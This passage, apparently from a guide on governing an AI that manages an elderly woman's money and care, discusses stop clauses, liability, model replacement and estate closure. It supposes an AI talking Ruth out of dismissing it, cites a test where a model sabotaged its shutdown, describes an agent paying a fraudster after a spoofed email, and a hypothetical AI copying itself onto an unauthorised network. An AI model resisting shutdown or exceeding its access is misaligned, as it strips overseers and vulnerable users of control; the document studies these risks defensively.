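#### A stop that works without capacity

Ruth can avoid much of this argument by separating a pause from a dismissal. During a pause, her trustee takes over the AI's work under a procedure that she chose while she had capacity. The pause doesn't revoke the trust or change who inherits.

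The specimen mandate treats a repeated objection as a changed wish, which can take two weeks to count. That is too slow for a stop, so she could add a clause:

> **7. Stopping you**
>
> If I ask anyone to stop you, in any words and whatever my state of mind, stop at once. You may still call 911. Tell my trustee and my advocate that you have stopped. Do not try to change my mind. My trustee will pay my bills for 14 days while my advocate finds out what is wrong. Start again only if they both agree in writing. A pause never raises a spending limit.

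Her trustee might spend five hours paying bills by hand during a two-week pause, which would cost $750. That is a reasonable amount to spend on taking a confused objection seriously, given the harm that ignoring a real one could do her. If she asks for a pause every week, the AI should stop dealing with her and do only bookkeeping for the trustee. The operator must also build the stop so that it works from outside the AI, for example by cancelling the AI's access to the bank.

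### Helping Ruth to decide

All these procedures depend on other people taking over at some point. Supported decision-making is meant to delay or avoid this. The Hawaii House of Representatives bill defines it as help from people the person chooses in understanding, making and communicating a decision. Under the 2017 Act, a court may not appoint a guardian if such support would meet the person's needs.

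For the house sale, Ruth might choose Tom and an old friend from church. They could take her to see the house, show her two cards that read "sell" and "wait", and explain one consequence of each. They would ask her to explain the choice back, then ask again two days later. If she gives the same answer and understands what it means, she has decided, and nobody needs to predict what she would have wanted.

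The AI could prepare the cards but could not be Ruth's supporter, because the Act, like the uniform act on directed trusts, allows only a legal person in that role. The Act treats technological assistance as a separate kind of help. Ruth should not choose the operator either, since it may gain or lose from what she decides.

#### Article 12

The strongest legal basis for this approach is Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, including control of their financial affairs. States must give them access to the support they need to exercise that capacity. Safeguards must ensure that this support respects the person's will and preferences, is free from conflicts of interest and undue influence, lasts for the shortest time possible, and is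 regularly reviewed by an independent authority.

In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted Article 12 as requiring states to replace guardianship and similar systems with supported decision-making. Many governments do not accept that reading. The United Kingdom has ratified the convention but still allows others to decide in a person's best interests. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so Ruth could not rely on it in an American court.

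#### People who can't decide even with help

Support has limits. If Ruth is unconscious, neither cards nor a patient friend can help her answer. In late dementia, she may say "yes" to both cards. Someone must still decide whether to sell the house, and calling that person a supporter would hide their power. It could also leave them with fewer duties than a guardian, who must at least file accounts.

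The committee answers that, when real efforts to find out what a person wants have failed, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. This is close to substituted judgment, and another person must still do the interpreting. So the objection is right that support can't replace substitution in every case. But it doesn't justify giving up on support for everyone with a diagnosis, because a person may have the capacity to make some decisions and not others.

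Her trust should therefore require people to try supported decision-making before each irreversible decision and to keep a short record of what they tried and how she responded. The trustee should decide for her only if this support fails.

### Reviewers who approve everything

A human veto is worth little if the human always agrees. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a computer automation bias.

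Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists on 50 breast scans. Each scan came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI, and some suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 46 percent.

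Ruth's trustee may find it harder to catch errors than the radiologists did, because they had the scan in front of them and the trustee may see only the AI's summary of the facts. The comparison is limited, since a test with planted errors is not normal work and reading a scan is different from approving a house sale.

Ruth's protector can use the same method to test the trustee. The protector could slip four false proposals a year in among the real ones, such as a duplicate invoice or a repair to a boiler Ruth doesn't own. The bank would block payment on any the trustee approved. A trustee who properly reads only 40 percent of proposals has an 82 percent chance of approving at least two of the four. For a trustee who reads 95 percent, the chance is about 1 percent. Two misses in a year would therefore be a good reason to look for another trustee, though a single miss could be bad luck.

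For large decisions, the AI should show the trustee the evidence before its recommendation, and include the best case against that recommendation. In the house sale, the AI should have been required to list the people it had not consulted, which would have led the trustee to the physiotherapist.

### What Article 22 guarantees

Whether a human really checks the AI's decisions also matters in European law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If Ruth lived in Ireland, this rule would cover an AI's decision to sell her house with no human involved.

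The three exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation that controls the data, decisions authorised by law, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use health data, which usually need explicit consent.

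European regulators' guidance requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so adding a person who only clicks "approve" does not avoid the rule. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the AI's recommendation to sell could count as the decision if Ruth's trustee always followed it.

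Article 22 gives Ruth less than she needs, though. The human who intervenes can be the operator's own employee. She has no general right to switch the AI off, although she can withdraw her consent if the operator relies on consent. She also can't contest a decision she doesn't know about, so her representative must do it for her. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules that keep the stricter limits mainly for sensitive information such as health data. American federal law has no general equivalent.

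### An AI that can talk Ruth into keeping it

Suppose Ruth tells the AI that she wants it gone. It could reply that it has saved her $11,000, that it found the night carer she likes, and that without it she might have to leave home. Each claim could be true, and she might change her mind without anyone else knowing she had asked.

Current AI is good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems shifted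 them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the topics, prepared for weeks and could win cash prizes.

Debaters coached by the AI that had beaten them still did worse than the AI. It lost this advantage when the researchers limited it to human speed and to messages of about 55 words, instead of nearly 300. The advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims the AI can fit into a conversation. People were poor at telling which claims were false, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones.

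In the fourth experiment, people could give away some or all of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. So the AI influenced what people did with real money, though the amounts were tiny.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

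These results don't show that Ruth's AI would try to keep its job. The researchers instructed the systems to persuade, and the participants were online volunteers discussing politics or charity with an unfamiliar system, not people with dementia talking to a familiar companion. Ruth might be harder to persuade because she may ignore long messages, or easier because she would talk to the AI every day for years. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect. Even if the effect faded later, that would not protect her if she signed something the same day.

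A limit on message length would help, but an AI held to human speed was still as persuasive as a coached champion. Clause 7 is safer because it keeps the AI out of the conversation altogether by forbidding it to argue. The operator could break that rule through a careless update, so the advocate should check the log for any conversation in which Ruth mentioned stopping. The trustee needs protection too, because the AI could just as easily persuade them that the house must be sold.

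Every three months, the advocate should also ask Ruth whether she wants to keep the AI. The AI's microphone should be off during this conversation, and nobody from the operator should be in the room.

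## Liability, replacement of the AI, and closing at death

Suppose Ruth is 85 and can no longer follow her accounts. Her trustee and health-care agent agree to buy her an annuity for $200,000. The trustee asks the bank to lift the AI's $6,500 monthly spending limit for a week. A fraudster who has broken into the insurer's email sends the AI new account details, and the AI pays the $200,000 into the fraudster's account. By the time the insurer asks where its money is, the account is empty.

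The fraudster owes the trust the money, but victims of this kind of fraud often recover nothing from the thief. The loss equals two years of the withdrawals that pay for Ruth's nursing home, so it matters whether anyone else must repay it.

### Who must repay the $200,000

#### The bank

The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers lose when someone takes money from their accounts without authority, but it may not cover Ruth's trust. U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* excludes accounts that a financial institution holds under a genuine trust agreement. It also excludes most bank wires, which are a common way to send $200,000.

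Even if the Act applied, it would probably not help. The official commentary on the Act's regulations, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, covers a consumer who gives another person access to an account and authority to make transfers. If that person exceeds the authority, the consumer bears the whole loss until she tells the bank to stop accepting the person's transfers. The law firm Goodwin applies the same reasoning to AI in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), which calls the division of losses between customers and banks largely settled.

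Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), is less sure and warns that banks could bear the risk of AI agents' mistakes. Little case law supports either view. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) reported that courts had yet to apply ordinary agency law to autonomous AI systems.

State law governs wire transfers, and every state has adopted much the same rule. Under the Arizona Legislature's *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*, a payment can bind the customer even if nobody authorised it, provided the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. The bank must also have followed any written restriction that the customer gave it in time.

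The trustee's letter to the bank could therefore determine who bears the loss. If the letter lifted the limit for every payment that week, the bank probably wouldn't have to refund the $200,000. If it allowed only one payment to the insurer's account number and the bank paid a different account, the bank probably would. The letter should give the account number as well as the insurer's name, because American banks can generally rely on the number when the two don't match.

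In England, banks must refund many customers who are tricked by fraudsters into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. It is unclear whether this rule applies when the fraudster tricks an AI instead of the customer.

#### The trustee

The claim against the trustee is for breach of trust. Ruth's representative would argue that a careful trustee would have lifted the limit for one account only, or made the payment themselves after phoning the insurer. If the court agreed, the trustee would have to restore the money from their own assets or professional insurance. A friend who serves as trustee often has no such insurance.

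The claim is weaker if the trustee properly delegated the work to the operator and supervised it, and weaker still in a directed trust. The trust document may also excuse ordinary carelessness.

A trustee normally brings the trust's claims against other people, but a trustee who is partly to blame has a reason not to investigate. Ruth's trust should let the protector start a claim instead and pay for it with the trust's money.

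#### The operator

The operator is the most promising defendant, because it supplied the system that made the mistake and may have accepted fiduciary duties. But Goodwin thinks the law does not settle disputes between users and AI payment companies. The result depends on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist. In the firm's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's stated limits but leaves too little time to clear customs. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. Ruth's representative could similarly argue that "pay the insurer" implied checking that the new account belonged to the insurer.

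In an example from *Acting with AI* (2026), a user asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking access at Davos, and the agent agrees to a five-figure sponsorship payment. The paper argues that the companies behind the agent may be liable if they let it make such commitments without spending caps, narrow authority or a confirmation step. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to pay may share the fault. If a court put 30 percent of the fault on Ruth's trustee, it might order the operator to pay only $140,000, and Ruth would have to recover the other $60,000 from the trustee.

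*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that whoever is best able to prevent or control a risk should be responsible for it. The agent's provider would be responsible for missing logs and for payments the agent makes outside its authority, and the account holder would be responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings. This is only a proposal, but Ruth's lawyer could write the same division into the operator's contract.

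The contract must also say what evidence the operator keeps of the AI's actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes two companies' AI agents settling a payment using digital keys. The keys prove that each agent may connect to the other's system, but not that either company authorised the payment. The operator should therefore record which model acted, what it read and which instruction it relied on.

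Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees. For Ruth that would be $5,700, less than 3 percent of the loss. Her lawyer should remove that limit or raise it to at least the largest sum the AI can move.

#### The model's developer

If the operator rents its model from another company, Ruth probably has no contract with that developer. American courts also generally reject negligence and product-liability claims for purely financial loss.

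The European Union has widened product liability to cover AI. Its revised directive makes producers strictly liable for defects in software, including defects that arise when a system learns after release, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Member states had until December 2026 to adopt it. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. It might help Ruth if a defective AI caused her to miss her heart medicine, but not if the AI paid a fraudster.

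#### An AI-managed company

If an AI-managed company did the operator's job, it would have the duties set by its contract and general law. Under Delaware's draft, its owner would be liable only in limited cases, such as fraud or too little capital, so anyone with a claim would depend mainly on the company's own money.

### When the company that owes the money cannot pay

A court can order a company to pay $200,000, but Ruth gets nothing if the company has no money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi injured a man in New York. The company that owned the taxi had two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000, and Carlton allegedly controlled ten such companies. The state's highest court held that carrying only the minimum insurance did not by itself make Carlton personally liable.

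An operator could also face many such claims at once. Suppose it has $250,000 and the same fraud costs 40 clients $200,000 each. The operator owes them $8 million, so each gets about 3 cents on the dollar.

The table compares four protections. The amounts are illustrative, ignore legal costs, and assume that each protection covers the loss and that victims share any limited sum equally.

| Protection | Ruth's payment if she is the only victim | Her payment if 40 clients lose $200,000 each | Main weakness |
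|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 minimum capital | $200,000 | $6,250 | The company may have lost it by then |
| $1 million compulsory insurance, shared by all clients | $200,000 | $25,000 | The policy may exclude the loss |
| Personal liability of a named human with $400,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | The person may go bankrupt |
| $900,000 bond for Ruth's trust alone | $200,000 | $200,000 | She probably pays for it |

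A separate bond protects Ruth best because other victims cannot use it up. It must cover the operator's failure to perform its duties. A bond that covers only theft by the operator's staff would not pay, because nobody at the operator stole anything. At an assumed price of 0.5 percent a year, a $900,000 bond would cost $4,500 a year. She could buy a smaller one while the bank's limits are in force and increase it before a large purchase.

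*Delegation Rights* suggests that regulators could require high-risk providers to have insurance or a bond before certifying them. Compulsory insurance would also protect third parties, such as a carer the AI underpaid. Ruth's lawyer should check any insurance policy for AI exclusions and for low limits on losses from forged payment instructions.

Making one human personally liable would rarely raise enough money to cover a large failure, but it gives that person a strong reason to prevent one. They would need the power to suspend the AI, or they would be liable for something they couldn't control. Minimum capital is the weakest protection, because the company can lose that money before Ruth makes her claim.

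### Deciding which AI acted

The AI that paid the fraudster may have been several programs. One copy of a model might have read the email, a cheaper model from another company might have updated the insurer's details, and a third program might have sent the money. The operator may have shut down all three by the next morning.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) separates two problems of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human who can be held responsible for it. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that courts can penalise the right unit and change its behaviour.

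In a hypothetical case, a user asks an AI to improve a slow internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and works with models from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI finds that the group used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the models no longer exist, and no one claims ownership of the agent that approved the connection.

It is hard to count the agents in a group of AIs. Copies can share goals or compete, models from different companies can work together, and one agent can gradually have all its parts replaced. Two agents can also behave alike for different reasons. A penalty on the wrong agent would not deter the one that caused the harm.

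Arbel and his co-authors propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. An action would legally count as the company's only if it used the company's digital key. The managing AI could give other AIs limited permissions that it could later cancel, such as permission to read messages but spend nothing, or to spend up to $100. A public registry would let banks check these permissions and would identify the human owners.

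They think this would solve the thick problem too. Because an AI needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, it would share control of the company only with AIs that had the same goals. They accept that AIs may misjudge each other, but they expect badly run companies to run out of money while better ones survive. That might improve the market over time, but it would not protect Ruth if her money was in a company that failed.

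Thin identity is mostly enough for her claim. Her contract should make the operator responsible for every copy, model and subcontractor it uses, so she needn't prove which one failed. The operator can also limit its programs' permissions now, without a new kind of company. If the program that read outside emails had been unable to change account details, the fraudster's message would have been much less dangerous.

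### Replacing the model

Ruth may need care for 15 years or more, but developers withdraw models much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 to developers in February 2025 and withdrew it from its developer service that July. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus lasted about 22 months, from March 2024 to January 2026. If each model lasted that long, Ruth would need about eight in 15 years.

Anthropic's retirement policy promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The company has also committed to preserving models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but these won't help Ruth if Anthropic no longer offers the model to her operator. Arbel and colleagues note that one reason for this commitment was concern that models might try to avoid being shut down. They also cite a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial attempts.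 That result is a good reason to make replacement possible without the old model's cooperation, though it does not show how current models behave.

#### What changes and what must move

A new model can interpret the same mandate differently. Clause 4 lets Ruth have antibiotic tablets if she "usually seems content." One model might count her humming along to the radio as contentment, while another might give more weight to a bad night. The trustee and health-care agent should compare both models' answers to the same cases before the new model takes over.

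A personal model is harder to replace. If the operator fine-tuned the old model on Ruth's letters and answers, it would usually have to repeat the training on the new one. The operator therefore needs the original material, plus some of her answers kept out of the training to test the new model.

The trustee should hold a current copy of everything a successor would need, in ordinary file formats. This includes every dated version of the mandate, the AI's log, contracts, unpaid bills, unfinished promises and the list of approved suppliers. The bank accounts, email address and phone number should belong to the trust or trustee. Otherwise, a care agency could keep writing to an address that nobody reads after the operator is replaced. The operator should have only a separate login that the trustee can cancel.

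#### Who approves an upgrade

The operator can propose an upgrade, but the trustee should approve it in writing after an independent tester has repeated the trials. The health-care agent should also approve any change that could affect advice about treatment. The operator may install an urgent security repair at once if it tells the trustee the same day.

Testing the new model on past cases and simulated emergencies takes two months, so 60 days' notice leaves no time for a trial of recommendations. If the new model isn't ready, a human must pay Ruth's bills.

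An operator could avoid the forced retirement of its model by running an open-weight one, which it can download and keep. But if the model's training ended when Ruth was 78, it would not cover the frauds or benefit rules of her nineties. The model would still need upgrades, though her trustee would have more control over their timing.

### If the operator fails or changes hands

A bankrupt operator might stop work suddenly, or continue with too few staff to notice errors. In the United States, a clause that ends a contract because one side goes bankrupt is generally unenforceable, and the trustee may need the court's permission to end the contract for another reason. Ruth's money should be safe from the operator's creditors if a bank holds it for the trust, and the trustee should still be able to cancel the operator's access to that account.

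A sale of the operator's shares is easier to miss, because the operator remains the same legal person and its contract with Ruth normally continues. The new owner might run a chain of care homes and want to fill them. The contract should require 90 days' notice of any sale and let the trustee end it without a fee.

The buyer may also get Ruth's data. The genetic-testing company 23andMe had data on about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. A nonprofit led by its co-founder later bought most of the business. Ruth's contract should bar the operator from transferring her records, or any model trained on them, without the trustee's written consent.

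### A handover to a named human

Ruth's trust should name a standby manager, such as a professional fiduciary, while she is still 78. This person works for the trustee and does not own the trust's money. The procedure could run as follows:

1. **Every January:** The standby manager runs Ruth's affairs for two days using only the trustee's copies, and lists anything missing.
2. **First day of a handover:** The trustee cancels the AI's access to the bank and email. The standby manager pays urgent bills and calls the care home and health-care agent.
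3. **By day three:** The operator delivers its latest records, including payments in progress and promises the AI has made. The trustee compares them with the last monthly copy.
4. **By day fourteen:** An accountant checks the records against the bank's statements, and the advocate visits Ruth to see whether her care has changed.
5. **Before a new AI starts:** The new system passes its tests and makes recommendations while the standby manager continues to pay.
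6. **At the end:** The old operator deletes its working copies and confirms this in writing. The trustee keeps a full set for possible claims.

Paying Ruth's bills by hand for three months would cost nearly $4,900 at $750 every two weeks, so the trust should keep $5,000 in reserve for this. If the trustee also resigned or died, a successor trustee named in the trust would take title to the money.

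### Closing the arrangement at death

Suppose Ruth dies at 90 on a Sunday night in March, and the AI is due to pay the nursing home $10,800 for April the next morning. With few exceptions, the powers of her financial agent and health-care agent end when she dies, as a guardian's would. State laws generally protect a financial agent who acts in good faith before learning of the death.

The trustee's authority continues, so the AI's link to the trust's bank account might still work. Ruth should add a clause to the mandate:

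> **8. When I die**
>
> When my trustee tells you that I have died, stop all payments and stop sending messages for me. Keep every record. After that, do only what my trustee asks in writing. If anyone else says I have died, tell my trustee and continue my care until my trustee answers.

The last sentence prevents a false report of her death from cutting off her care.

#### What the trustee and executor do

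The trustee must protect the property, pay the final bills and taxes, and give what remains to the animal shelter. Ruth's executor handles anything outside the trust. In England, too, a lasting power of attorney ends at death, and the executor takes over the estate.

The trustee may have to return some money. Social Security pays each month's benefit the following month and pays nothing for the month of death, so if Ruth died in March, the trustee must not spend the payment that arrives in April. If Medicaid paid for her nursing home, the state may also claim repayment. The trustee should set aside a reserve before paying the shelter.

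Final accounts start from the last accounts an accountant checked and show everything the trust received, spent and still holds. An independent accountant should compare them with the bank's own statements. The shelter should receive the accounts before it accepts its share. In states that follow the Uniform Trust Code, a model law, the shelter usually has one year to sue over a problem that a report adequately disclosed, and five years otherwise.

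The shelter has good reason to question high fees or a missing $200,000, but little reason to complain that the AI underspent on Ruth's care, because the shelter receives the savings. Ruth's executor may be able to bring a claim for neglect, so the executor should not be the trustee or anyone connected with the operator.

#### Her data and the model trained on her

After Ruth dies, the trustee needs the AI's log until the deadline for claims has passed, but the operator has no need to keep a copy of her voice. European data-protection law generally doesn't cover the dead, and American privacy laws vary, so she should specify by contract which data is kept and which is deleted.

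After Ruth dies, the operator should deliver the log, then delete her conversations, health records and any personal model, including backups. Deletion is practical only if the operator stored them separately. If it also used her conversations to train a model for all its clients, it could not reliably remove what that model had learned from them, so the contract should ban such training from the start. The contract should also ban anyone from using her personal model to speak as her after her death, since a fraudster could use it to fake a message to Tom or the shelter.

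#### If Ruth wants her companion to continue

Ruth might instead want her AI companion to keep running after she dies. She could leave $50,000 in a trust for this, with a company charging the trust $400 a month to host the companion. If the company switched it off after a year but kept sending bills, Ruth would be dead and the companion could not sue, so neither could challenge the charges.

Crawford argues that the old rule requiring identifiable beneficiaries existed mainly so that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. She thinks current law most likely allows a trust to maintain an AI companion forever, even though the rule would normally require an identifiable beneficiary.

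While Ruth was alive, somebody with legal standing could have claimed the $200,000 on her behalf. A trust for a companion has no beneficiary to act for, so there may be nobody with standing to complain about the hosting bills.

For any such trust, Ruth's lawyer should name an enforcer with the right to inspect the accounts, sue the trustee and charge reasonable costs to the trust. The operator should not have this role, because it receives the monthly fee. The trust document should also set an end date and require that the remaining money go to the shelter if the companion can no longer run.
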